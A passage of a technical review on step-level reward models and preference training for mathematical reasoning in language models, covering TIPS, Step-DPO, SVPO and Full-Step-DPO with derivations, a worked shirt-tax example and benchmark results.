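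The method raised F1 over judging each solution separately, from 49.8 to 58.3 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the Omni-MATH part. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was both the source of the scores and the base of the scorer. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 chips, against 4.25 hours for ordinary training on the human labels of the same solutions. The average F1 over the four parts is about 48, higher than the Qwen team's rollout labels achieved with a smaller model but lower than PRM800K. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the scorer to pick the best of eight answers, it reached 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for the supervised scorers they tested.

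They conclude that a scorer can be useful without locating errors perfectly. That is reasonable for choosing among complete answers, where mistakes about individual steps can average out. It is less reasonable for preference training on single steps, where a wrong label can reverse a training pair and train the policy to prefer the mistake.

TIPS, a method from Fan and colleagues, requires labels for whether each final answer is correct, but none for the steps. A model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning applies the resulting credit to everything the model wrote, including the step labels, in the expectation that checking steps carefully leads to better predictions.

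An inequality in the paper sets out when this should work. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning and $R$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. With $H$ for uncertainty, $I$ for shared information and $P_e$ for the rate of wrong predictions,

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

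where $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. The reasoning has to contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess at first sight, the final predictions are accurate, and the step labels nearly settle the outcome. The bound concerns the information in the reasoning and does not guarantee that the step labels the model prints are right.

In practice they were often right. Training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, ahead of the prompted GPT and Claude models and slightly behind OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 87.9. The gain depended on the written reasoning. Training added 13.9 points to a related model when it reasoned before labelling, but only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone.

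The failures also fit the inequality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. On a benchmark of agents that use tools, the average gains were 2.5 to 5.4 points, and a model became worse on one part of the benchmark. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case no visible step is clearly wrong.

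Known answers may therefore be enough for good correctness labels in mathematics if the model already reasons well. Pseudo-labels without such a mechanism remain poor, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds step annotation particularly important for locating errors. Neither TIPS nor the unsupervised scorer estimates how likely a particular policy is to succeed after a step. A method that trains on values or advantages still needs rollouts, or a second model that predicts their results, and it needs new rollouts or predictions as the policy changes.

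## DPO on pairs of next steps

The shirt example has already shown step-level DPO at work, in the calculation that gave a loss of 0.654 for the two tax steps. The method takes two sibling steps and trains the policy to prefer the better one. With $s$ for the prefix, $a_w$ for the preferred step and $a_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

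This is the ordinary DPO loss with the prefix as the question and the step as the answer. Existing DPO software can compute it without changes, but finding the pairs takes new work.

### Why the shared prefix cancels

A developer could also give DPO two longer texts, each made of the shared steps followed by one of the siblings. The result would be the same. Call the shared steps $p$, so that $s=(x,p)$. Log-probabilities add up along a text:

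$$\log\pi_\theta(p,a\mid x) = \log\pi_\theta(p\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,p)$$

The same holds for the reference model. Subtracting one equation from the other and multiplying by $\beta$ splits the implicit reward into a part for the shared steps and a part for the new step:

$$\hat r_\theta\big(x,(p,a)\big) = \hat r_\theta(x,p) + \hat r_\theta(s,a)$$

Both texts contain the same $p$, so the first part disappears when DPO subtracts one reward from the other:

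$$\hat r_\theta\big(x,(p,a_w)\big) - \hat r_\theta\big(x,(p,a_l)\big) = \hat r_\theta(s,a_w) - \hat r_\theta(s,a_l)$$

Suppose the policy gives the shared steps a log-probability of −20 and the reference model gives them −22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shared steps add 0.2 to both rewards. The rewards become 0.24 and 0.16 instead of 0.04 and −0.04, but their difference is still 0.08.

The equality holds for any policy parameters, so the gradients are also equal and cancel. The loss therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the log-probability of the correct sale price. That probability can still drift because the same weights produce every token, but training no longer directly penalizes the correct early steps. The cancellation is exact only if the two prefixes match token for token.

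The value of the prefix cancels in the same way:

$$A(s,a_w) - A(s,a_l) = \big(Q(s,a_w) - V(s)\big) - \big(Q(s,a_l) - V(s)\big) = Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a_l)$$

Ranking siblings by value or by advantage therefore gives the same pairs, so a developer who only wants pairs doesn't need to estimate $V(s)$. The normalising term $\beta\log Z(s)$ also cancels, as it does for two answers to the same question.

None of this works for steps with different prefixes. Adding 3 dollars of tax and the later step that repairs the wrong tax both have a value of 0.875, but the repair has an advantage of 0.75, while adding the tax has an advantage of 0.25. A DPO comparison of the two steps would also contain two different normalising terms, which would not cancel.

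### What a pair leaves out

The two tax steps differ in value by 0.75. Another pair might differ by only 0.1, but the loss would treat both pairs identically because each pair records only which step was better. *CPL* (2024), a method for training on the steps of a plan, reports that advantage gaps vary widely between pairs and therefore adds estimates of these gaps to DPO. A pair also doesn't record how good either step is in absolute terms. If both siblings are mistakes, one with a value of 0.1 and the other with 0.05, the loss still raises the log-probability of the first.

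Steps without siblings enter the loss only as context. If a solution has 16 steps and a developer finds an alternative only for the ninth, the other 15 contribute nothing to the gradient. *Full-Step-DPO* criticizes Step-DPO for this, since Step-DPO takes its pairs only from first errors. Siblings are also hard to find in records of old solutions or agent runs, where each prefix usually has a single continuation, so someone has to go back to the prefix and sample another.

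### Which policy the pairs train

A set of pairs tells the policy which steps to favour, but not by how much. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' token-level reading of DPO in *From r to Q\** supplies one possible amount. Adding up the paper's per-token equation over a whole step, when only the final answer earns a reward, gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = V^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

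where $V^*$ is again the best achievable reward, KL penalty included, here before and after the step. Between siblings $V^*(s)$ cancels, so the gap in implicit reward is the gap in $V^*$. Whole-answer DPO has to infer this gap from many complete solutions, whereas a sibling pair gives direct evidence of its sign.

The size of the gap is another matter, because $V^*$ is not the value that rollouts measure. Rollouts estimate how often the reference model succeeds from a given point. $V^*$ supposes that the optimal policy finishes the solution and pays a KL penalty for doing so. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it has a closed form. If the reference model succeeds with probability $q$, then

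$$V^* = \beta\log\big(1 - q + q\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the success rates of 7/8 and 1/8 after the two tax steps become values of 0.987 and 0.792, which shrinks the gap from 0.75 to 0.195. The wrong tax step lowers the value only a little because the optimal policy would go on to repair the error more than 99.9% of the time. Dividing the gap by $\beta$ gives 1.95, the logarithm of 7, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the good step over the bad one by 7, the ratio of the two success rates.

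Using the rollout values as rewards for single steps multiplies the same preference by about 1,800. The two optima differ because DPO on siblings never sums the advantages, which add up to the outcome over a whole solution. It treats each step as a separate problem and ignores what the improved policy could do later. So besides reducing noise, step-level DPO has a different optimum from whole-answer DPO at the same $\beta$, one that avoids mistakes much more strongly. That is probably an improvement for a real model, which can't repair nearly every mistake.

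Yu, Wu and colleagues tie DPO on sibling steps to this second target in a theorem. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, propose a way of concentrating training on the most critical step of a solution, which they tested with DPO, KTO, ORPO and two other methods. Their Theorem 5.3 supposes that the reference model writes the prefixes and both siblings, and that the advantage, measured under the reference model, determines the preferences. The policy that minimises the DPO loss then also solves

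$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i e^{A(s_i,a_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big]$$

where $y$ is a solution with steps $a_i$ after prefixes $s_i$. This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own steps, with a weight on each. At $\beta = 0.1$, the right tax gets a weight of about 12 and the wrong tax a weight of about 0.007.

The proof follows an earlier one by Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. A weighted log-likelihood is highest when each step's probability is proportional to its frequency times its weight, so the solution at each prefix is $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$. DPO arrives at the same policy if the chance of one step beating another follows the Bradley-Terry model with the advantage as the reward:

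$$p(a_1\succ a_2\mid s) = \sigma\big(A(s,a_1) - A(s,a_2)\big)$$

This condition asks for more than a binary preference. Each label can be binary, but the labels have to be random, and the odds must reflect the size of the advantage gap. If a step wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with a sibling, the DPO loss is lowest when their log-ratios differ by $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\beta$. The rule for assigning labels therefore changes the optimum a great deal:

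| How the labels arise | Share of comparisons that the right tax wins | Optimal gap between log-ratios, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on the advantages | 68% | 7.5 |
| Higher advantage wins, with one label in 100 wrong | 99% | 46 |
| Higher advantage always wins | 100% | No finite optimum |

Under the theorem's condition, the wrong tax would have to win about a third of the time, and even a step that guarantees success would beat one that guarantees failure only 73% of the time. Step-level methods instead normally prefer the step with the better score. Noise in the rollout estimates doesn't replace the Bradley-Terry randomness, since eight rollouts rank the two tax steps wrongly less than 0.1% of the time. With fixed labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the data doesn't record the size of the advantage, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate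 and the number of epochs.

The proof also assumes exact advantages, pairs that cover every step the reference model might write, and a policy flexible enough to fit each prefix separately. Yu and colleagues state the theorem for "a conceptual variant" of their method, but the procedure they ran keeps the step with the highest advantage and compares two continuations from there to the end of the solution. The theorem is best read as describing what a policy would learn from ideal step pairs, and as a reason to think that training on real ones changes the policy in roughly the same way.

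### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) made the sibling-step loss widely known with *Step-DPO*. They build each pair in three stages from a mistake the model has made.

First, the reference model solves problems with known answers. The prompt ends in "Step 1:" so that the model numbers its steps. The team keeps the solutions with wrong final answers. Next, a person or GPT-4 reads each solution from the top and stops at the first error. That step becomes the rejected one, and everything before it becomes the prefix. Finally, the reference model writes several new continuations of the prefix. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the preferred step. A solution with the right answer can still contain a flawed step, so people or GPT-4 may check the preferred steps too.

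The two steps in a pair therefore get their labels from different sources. The rejected step failed a check of local correctness, while the preferred step led to a correct answer at least once and sometimes was also checked.

In one published pair, the problem is to find the least positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. The shared steps correctly reduce this to finding a positive number equivalent to −2505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds $12\times210$ and gets 30, although the sum is 15. The preferred step divides by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get the answer, 3. The two steps differ in approach and length as well as correctness, and the loss can't separate these differences, so the model has to learn from many pairs that the arithmetic was the problem.

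About 10,000 pairs were enough for the main experiments. Lai and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on them for eight epochs and models with more than 30 billion parameters for four. The table gives accuracy on MATH's 5,000 test questions and the gain on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Parameters | MATH before | MATH after | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 7B | 52.9% | 54.1% | +1.2 | 0.0 |
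| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 7B | 54.8% | 55.8% | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 32B | 54.9% | 56.9% | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 57B | 54.6% | 56.5% | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 70B | 56.9% | 59.5% | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 72B | 61.7% | 64.7% | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 72B | 69.4% | 70.8% | +1.4 | +1.6 |

A score near 55% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a 1-point gain for one small model is weak evidence by itself. The consistent gains across models are stronger evidence. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models gained more because supervised fine-tuning had left more of their ability unused. The smaller gain on MATH for Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had already had more training, fits this explanation. But the number of epochs also changed with model size, and the 72-billion-parameter models used a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

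A comparison of Step-DPO with whole-answer DPO used 5,000 training examples for each method. On MATH, DPO raised Qwen2-7B-SFT from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. Qwen2-72B-SFT rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and to 64.1% with Step-DPO. However, the Step-DPO examples also contain information about where the errors are. If GPT-4 found those errors, part of the gain may come from a stronger model's judgement and would not appear with a weaker judge.

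The team also tested whether the policy should write its own corrections. Training Qwen2-7B-SFT on steps corrected by GPT-4 gave 55.1% on MATH, against 55.8% with self-generated corrections. They attribute the difference to the reference model assigning GPT-4's wording a very low probability, which the policy then has trouble raising. Theorem 5.3 also requires the reference model to write both siblings. The difference is only 0.7 points on one small model, so this experiment supports self-generated steps less strongly than the theory does.

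### Other ways to find the pairs

Step-DPO is expensive mainly because it depends on people or GPT-4, and several methods avoid this dependence. *Step-Controlled DPO*, also from 2024, has the model produce solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step, so nobody has to look for the error. A possible weakness is that errors made on request may differ from those the model makes by itself.

MCTS-DPO, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore several next steps from each prefix. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, the method pairs high-value steps with low-value ones, basing the values on the model's evaluation of its own work. One search can supply pairs at many points in a solution, including points before any error. Process-based self-rewarding (2025) also uses a language model as judge. The model writes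 long solutions, the judge scores the steps, and step-wise DPO trains on the result. In both methods, the scores can miss the policy's own mistakes, because a model that calculates tax on the old price may also approve that step when judging.

The same survey describes CausalFlow, a method for agents that intervenes on individual steps of a failed run to find the ones that caused the failure. It then pairs each of these steps with a validated correction.

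Setlur and colleagues sample wrong solutions, estimate the value of every step using only rollouts, and cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest value. The preferred text is a complete correct solution. Unlike in the sibling format, it need not begin with the same steps, so the prefix doesn't cancel. Training can therefore still lower the probability of correct steps before the mistake, but it no longer penalizes the text after it.

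The gains were nevertheless large. On GSM8K and MATH, training 7-billion-parameter models this way matched supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions was equivalent to doubling the number of problems. Ordinary DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even after $\beta$ was tuned. Exact cancellation is evidently not essential if the rejected text ends at the right place. However, these comparisons are based on the number of problems and don't account for the rollouts, which add a good deal of computation.

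### Results from 2026

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) includes the broadest rerun of Step-DPO, covering seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the original 10,000 pairs. The average gain was 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Results on two other test sets ranged from a 1.5-point loss to a 9.6-point gain, but those sets have only 385 and 272 questions, so each score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points.

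Four of the seven models came out after the pairs, so they could not have generated the steps they trained on. If self-generated steps mattered much, these models should have gained noticeably less than the three older ones. They gained an average of 0.85 points on MATH, compared with 0.97 for the older models.

The study's main proposal is to train the model on what to do after a mistake, which Step-DPO never does. A second round of training puts the wrong step into the prefix. The preferred continuation flags the error and gives the corrected step, while the rejected one carries on without acknowledging it. Both continuations still share the same prefix, so the prefix, including the wrong step, cancels in the loss, and training does not encourage the model to make the mistake in order to fix it. In the shirt example, this rewards the repair, whose advantage of +0.75 is ignored by first-error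 labels.

Training on 8,416 such pairs, built from the Step-DPO data, raised the average gain over the starting models to 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of the errors raised it to 1.4 and 0.9. The second round added only a few tenths of a point to the gain from Step-DPO, but it depended on the first. Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 53.9% on MATH before any preference training, 53.1% after training only on corrections, and 55.6% after both rounds.

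Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) report much larger gains in a study of long reasoning, *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*. They first fine-tuned three models on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then compared several ways to continue training with the same data budget. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of solutions to each question and, in this study, rewards them only for their outcome.

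| Base model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

Step-DPO beats whole-answer DPO by 6 to 7.5 points and roughly matches reinforcement learning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the hardest mathematics set, the smallest model scored 24% with Step-DPO and 12% with DPO. Solutions can run to thousands of tokens, so a single label for the whole answer is much less informative than on GSM8K. That would explain why the advantage over DPO is several times larger than in Lai and colleagues' experiments. But the procedure for making pairs also differs, with new pairs drawn from the current policy in every round, and the study does not separate the effect of solution length from that of new pairs.

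The full method splits the model into a planner, which writes a short description of the next step, and an executor, which writes the step itself. Step-DPO trains the planner on sibling descriptions and the executor on sibling steps. This raised the three averages to 54.2%, 66.2% and 66.1%. Replacing Step-DPO with whole-answer DPO in the Llama version reduced its average to 55.3%, so the step pairs account for much of the result even with a planner.

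At the start of each round, the current policy also becomes the new reference model. The constant $\beta$ then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total, because the changes multiply across rounds.

Xiong and colleagues choose pairs without a judge. In each round they take about 3,000 prompts, select four steps per prompt and sample two candidates for each. Eight rollouts per candidate would come to about 192,000 completions a round. To save computation, they use a small model to write the rollouts for the easier benchmarks, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo to reweight them during generation with a learned estimate of their chance of success.

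A pair enters the training set only if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, meaning that one step is at least 1.5 times as likely to lead to a correct answer. The two tax steps differ by log 7, or 1.95, so they would easily pass. The token-level reading of DPO predicts the same difference in logarithms for the optimal policy, which gives the logarithmic scale some theoretical support.

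This scale is risky for noisy estimates, however. With plain counts from eight rollouts, two successes against one would pass the threshold, although chance could easily produce that difference, while seven against five would fail. Once a pair has passed, the size of its gap has no further effect, because the loss gives differences of 0.41 and 4 the same label.

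## Using the size of the value difference

Step-level DPO ignores how far apart two sibling steps are in value. A loss that uses the size of this difference could give more weight to pairs where the choice matters most, or it could match the strength of the model's preference to the difference instead of letting it grow without limit.

Both possibilities are visible in the gradient. Write $z$ for the difference in implicit reward between two siblings. The part of the loss that compares them has the gradient

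$$-\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)\big)$$

and pairwise methods differ only in the weight $w$. In step-level DPO, $w=\sigma(-z)$, which shrinks as the preference grows but never reaches zero. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under a modelling assumption, that reinforcement learning on the branches of one search tree has a gradient of the same form with a different weight. The value gap can therefore make $w$ larger or smaller, and it can also determine where $w$ reaches zero and the push ends.

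### SVPO's tree search

SVPO gets its values from Monte Carlo tree search. The question is the root of the tree, each branch adds a step, and each pass through the tree has four stages.

Selection starts at the question and repeatedly follows the step with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\bar p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches the edge of the tree. Here $Q$ is the step's average result so far, $N$ counts visits, $\bar p(a)$ is the average probability that the policy gives to the step's tokens, and $c$ is 1.25. The second term favours steps that the policy finds likely but the search has seldom tried. In the expansion stage, the policy writes five possible next steps. Evaluation looks only one step ahead. If that step finishes the solution, the result is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and if the solution is still unfinished, the result is 0. Backup then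 averages the result into the $Q$ of every step on the path.

One tree takes up to 60 passes, and each question gets up to ten trees or as many as it takes to find four correct solutions. Because unfinished solutions count as 0, $Q$ is not a rescaled success rate. If, of ten passes through a step, four reach the right answer and six stop early, $Q$ is 0.4 even though every finished pass succeeded.

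Chen and colleagues describe the preferred step as the one with the larger $Q$, but their algorithm for choosing pairs is stricter. The preferred step has the highest $Q$ among siblings that led to at least one correct answer, and the rejected step is chosen at random from steps that never led to one. The algorithm would therefore not reject the step with the wrong tax if the search had found the single recovery after it.

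The pairs are also not all siblings. For each preferred step, the algorithm looks for two rejected siblings, one "cousin" at the same depth but with a different prefix, and one finished wrong solution of a different length. Up to half of the comparisons therefore lack a shared prefix, and training on them can lower the probability of correct early steps, as whole-answer DPO does. Chen and colleagues include these comparisons because their decoding method has to compare partial solutions with different prefixes.

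### The value head and the loss

A value head is a small output layer that predicts a value instead of the next token. In SVPO, it is a single linear layer followed by a tanh function, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. Its input is the model's internal representation at the last token of a step. The value model shares all its other weights with the policy, which saves a lot of memory compared with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in RLHF, because PPO typically needs a separate value model.

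Write $V_\phi$ for the head's output, $\Delta v$ for the difference between its outputs after the two steps, and $m$ for a fixed margin. The SVPO loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVPO}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma(z)}_{\text{preference}} + \underbrace{\max(0,\,m-\Delta v)}_{\text{margin}} + \underbrace{\big(z-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta v]\big)^2}_{\text{tying}}$$

The preference term is step-level DPO. The margin term trains the head to score the preferred step at least $m$ higher than the rejected one. The tying term pulls the policy's implicit reward gap towards the head's value gap. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant, so this term's gradient passes only through the policy's implicit reward.

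The training run adds two more loss terms, a supervised fine-tuning loss and the squared error between the head's output and the search value. In the shirt example, the success rates of 7/8 and 1/8 rescale to 0.75 and −0.75 in SVPO's range. Suppose the head, still in training, outputs 0.4 for the good step and 0.1 for the bad one. The policy's implicit reward gap is 0.08, as before, and the published margin is 0.5.

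| Term | Calculation | Loss | Weight in training | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | $-\log\sigma(0.08)$ | 0.654 | 1 | 0.654 |
| Margin | $0.5 - 0.3$ | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tying | $(0.08-0.3)^2$ | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Value error | Mean of $(0.4-0.75)^2$ and $(0.1+0.75)^2$ | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The weights in the table come from the paper's appendix, except for the preference term's weight of 1, which is an assumption because the appendix doesn't list one. Chen and colleagues include the fine-tuning loss, with a weight of 5, because preference training can easily degrade a model.

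Only the tying term makes the policy's preference depend on the size of the value gap, and its weight is tiny. With these numbers, it pushes the policy about a thousand times less than the preference term does. It still gives the loss a finite optimum, because $w$ is now $\sigma(-z)+0.002(\Delta v - z)$, which reaches zero once $z$ is large enough. The next table shows where this happens if the head is exact and the other terms have no effect on the policy. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to success rates of 0.6 and 0.5.

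| Weight of the tying term | Optimal $z$ for a value gap of 1.5 | Optimal $z$ for a value gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (step-level DPO) | No finite optimum | No finite optimum |
| 0.001 (published) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

At the published weight, the term limits extreme preferences, but the model learns almost the same preference for pairs with large value differences as for pairs with small ones. Matching the learned preferences to the value differences would take a weight nearer 1.

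A heavier weight would also make the choice of scale matter, because doubling the range of the values has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Chen and colleagues calculate that value gaps between −2 and 2 let the policy's odds change by a factor of up to $e^{20}$ at $\beta=0.1$. For the tax steps, an exact match would multiply the odds by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, compared with 1,800 for values between 0 and 1.

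### What training added and what search added

Chen and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on 27,000 solutions that mix text with Python code. The search used about 15,000 questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, without their written solutions, and produced 56,000 complete correct solutions. Preference training lasted one epoch. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses are harder test sets from outside the training distribution.

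| Training | Decoding | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Greedy | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| Whole-solution DPO | Greedy | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without the tying term | Greedy | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| SVPO | Greedy | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |
| SVPO | Beam search, 1 kept | 85.9 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| SVPO | Beam search, 3 kept | 86.5 | 67.2 | 55.3 | 40.8 |

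Greedy decoding takes the policy's most likely token at each step and does not use the value head, so its results show how training changed the policy. SVPO gained 2.6 points over SFT on MATH and 4.0 on GSM8K. These gains were far larger than those from whole-solution DPO.

Removing the tying term lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 1.5 on GSM8K. Each drop is within about two standard errors, but accuracy fell on all four test sets, so the term probably helped. It is less clear how it helped at a weight of 0.001. It may have limited the differences in implicit reward within cousin pairs, which can grow large because these pairs compare several steps at once.

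The largest gains on MATH came from using the value head while answering. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes this procedure, step-level beam search. The policy samples five next steps for each partial solution, the value head scores them, and the search keeps only the best one or three partial solutions. This added 4.9 points on MATH when the search kept one and 7.7 when it kept three. The search requires at least five times as much sampling as greedy decoding, so a majority vote over the same number of samples would be a fairer comparison.

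AlphaMath, which has a value head but no step-level preference training, scored 53.6% on MATH with greedy decoding and 66.3% with the wider beam. SVPO's lead over it shrank from 5.9 points to 0.9, although the two systems also had different training data. Similarly, on Llama-3-8B, SVPO training added 2.3 points on MATH and the wider beam added another 7.5. A developer who can run beam search may therefore gain little from the preference training, and one who needs fast greedy answers gets only the gain from training, which is the smaller of the two.

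The head needs the squared-error term when the beam keeps more than one partial solution. When Chen and colleagues removed the term, the wider beam scored only 56.7% on MATH, below greedy decoding. The margin term mostly trains the head to rank competing steps, which is enough when the beam keeps one partial solution and compares its possible next steps. A wider beam compares steps with different prefixes, so their values must be on a common scale.

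All these scores are now out of date. By early 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model of the same size, scored 72.8% on a 500-question subset of MATH with greedy decoding and no Python.

### Why the value head held up better

After training, the implicit reward and the value head can both rank a pair of steps. Chen and colleagues compared them on 10,633 new pairs, built by searching 200 test questions from each of GSM8K and MATH. The implicit reward was very accurate on the training pairs but poor on the new ones. The value head was more stable, even when it was trained only on the margin term, without the sizes of the values, so its advantage doesn't come only from richer labels.

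Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference for whole answers. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, they compared DPO's implicit reward with separately trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training set, but on data from other sources the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

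*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. Suppose a preferred step reads "the tax is 3 dollars" and another solution reads "10% of 30 is 3". The implicit reward adds up probabilities of particular tokens, and the probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so raising those of the first wording can lower those of the second. A value head uses an internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for two wordings with the same meaning.

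In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on a few fixed replies and then tested them on paraphrases of those replies. The explicit reward ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked about 2% correctly. After training on a maths dataset, the explicit reward reached 98.8% accuracy on a different set of maths answers, while the implicit reward reached 51.5%, close to chance.

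The explicit reward isn't always better. When both kinds of reward model were trained on general chat data and tested on maths and code, the implicit one scored 72.0% and the explicit one 62.1%. SVPO's test is closer to the case that favours the explicit reward, because it uses familiar kinds of problem in new words, but Razin and colleagues tested only whole answers.

The difference also affects repeated training, where a reward is used to label the policy's new outputs. Lin and colleagues trained a chat model this way for two rounds. Labels from the explicit reward raised its win rate against GPT-4 to 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for labels from the implicit reward.

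### Weighting every step in a solution

Full-Step-DPO uses scores to divide credit within complete solutions. It keeps ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions, so it needs no siblings, and multiplies each step's part of the DPO gradient by a weight $\alpha_i$:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^w\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)-\sum_i\alpha_i^l\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)\Big)\Big]$$

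$$\alpha_i^w=\frac{e^{\tau r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau r_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^l=\frac{e^{-\tau r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau r_j}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the step's score from a process reward model and $\tau$ sets how much the scores count. Training pushes hardest to raise the probability of high-scoring steps in the preferred solution and to lower the probability of low-scoring steps in the rejected solution.

The scores take little compute to learn. *Full-Step-DPO* samples 32 solutions per problem and labels every step 1 or 0 according to whether its solution is correct, without extra rollouts. A correct step in a wrong solution gets a 0, but the best prediction for a prefix is the share of solutions starting with it that are correct, so with enough data the scorer learns the step value. Generating the data took 8.5 hours of A100 computing time. Adding rollouts changed the scorer's accuracy by only about a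 point when it picked the best of 15 answers.

If the scorer's outputs equal the values in the shirt example, the rejected solution gets these weights:

| Step in the rejected solution | Score | Weight at $\tau=0.5$ (published) | Weight at $\tau=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale price is 30 | 0.625 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Add tax of 4 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Two shirts cost 68 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

At the published setting, the weights are close to equal. With scores between 0 and 1, no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. A higher $\tau$ reduces the penalty on the correct sale price but puts most of the penalty on the last step, whose multiplication is accurate, because the scores measure value, which stays low after a mistake. Using advantages would penalize the wrong tax more than the total.

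The weights also sum to 1 in every solution. The paper treats $\tau=0$ as ordinary DPO, but each step of a ten-step solution would then have a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Longer solutions therefore get a weaker training signal per step, which may account for some of the difference from DPO in the results. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on MATH, then on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
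|---|---|---|---|---|
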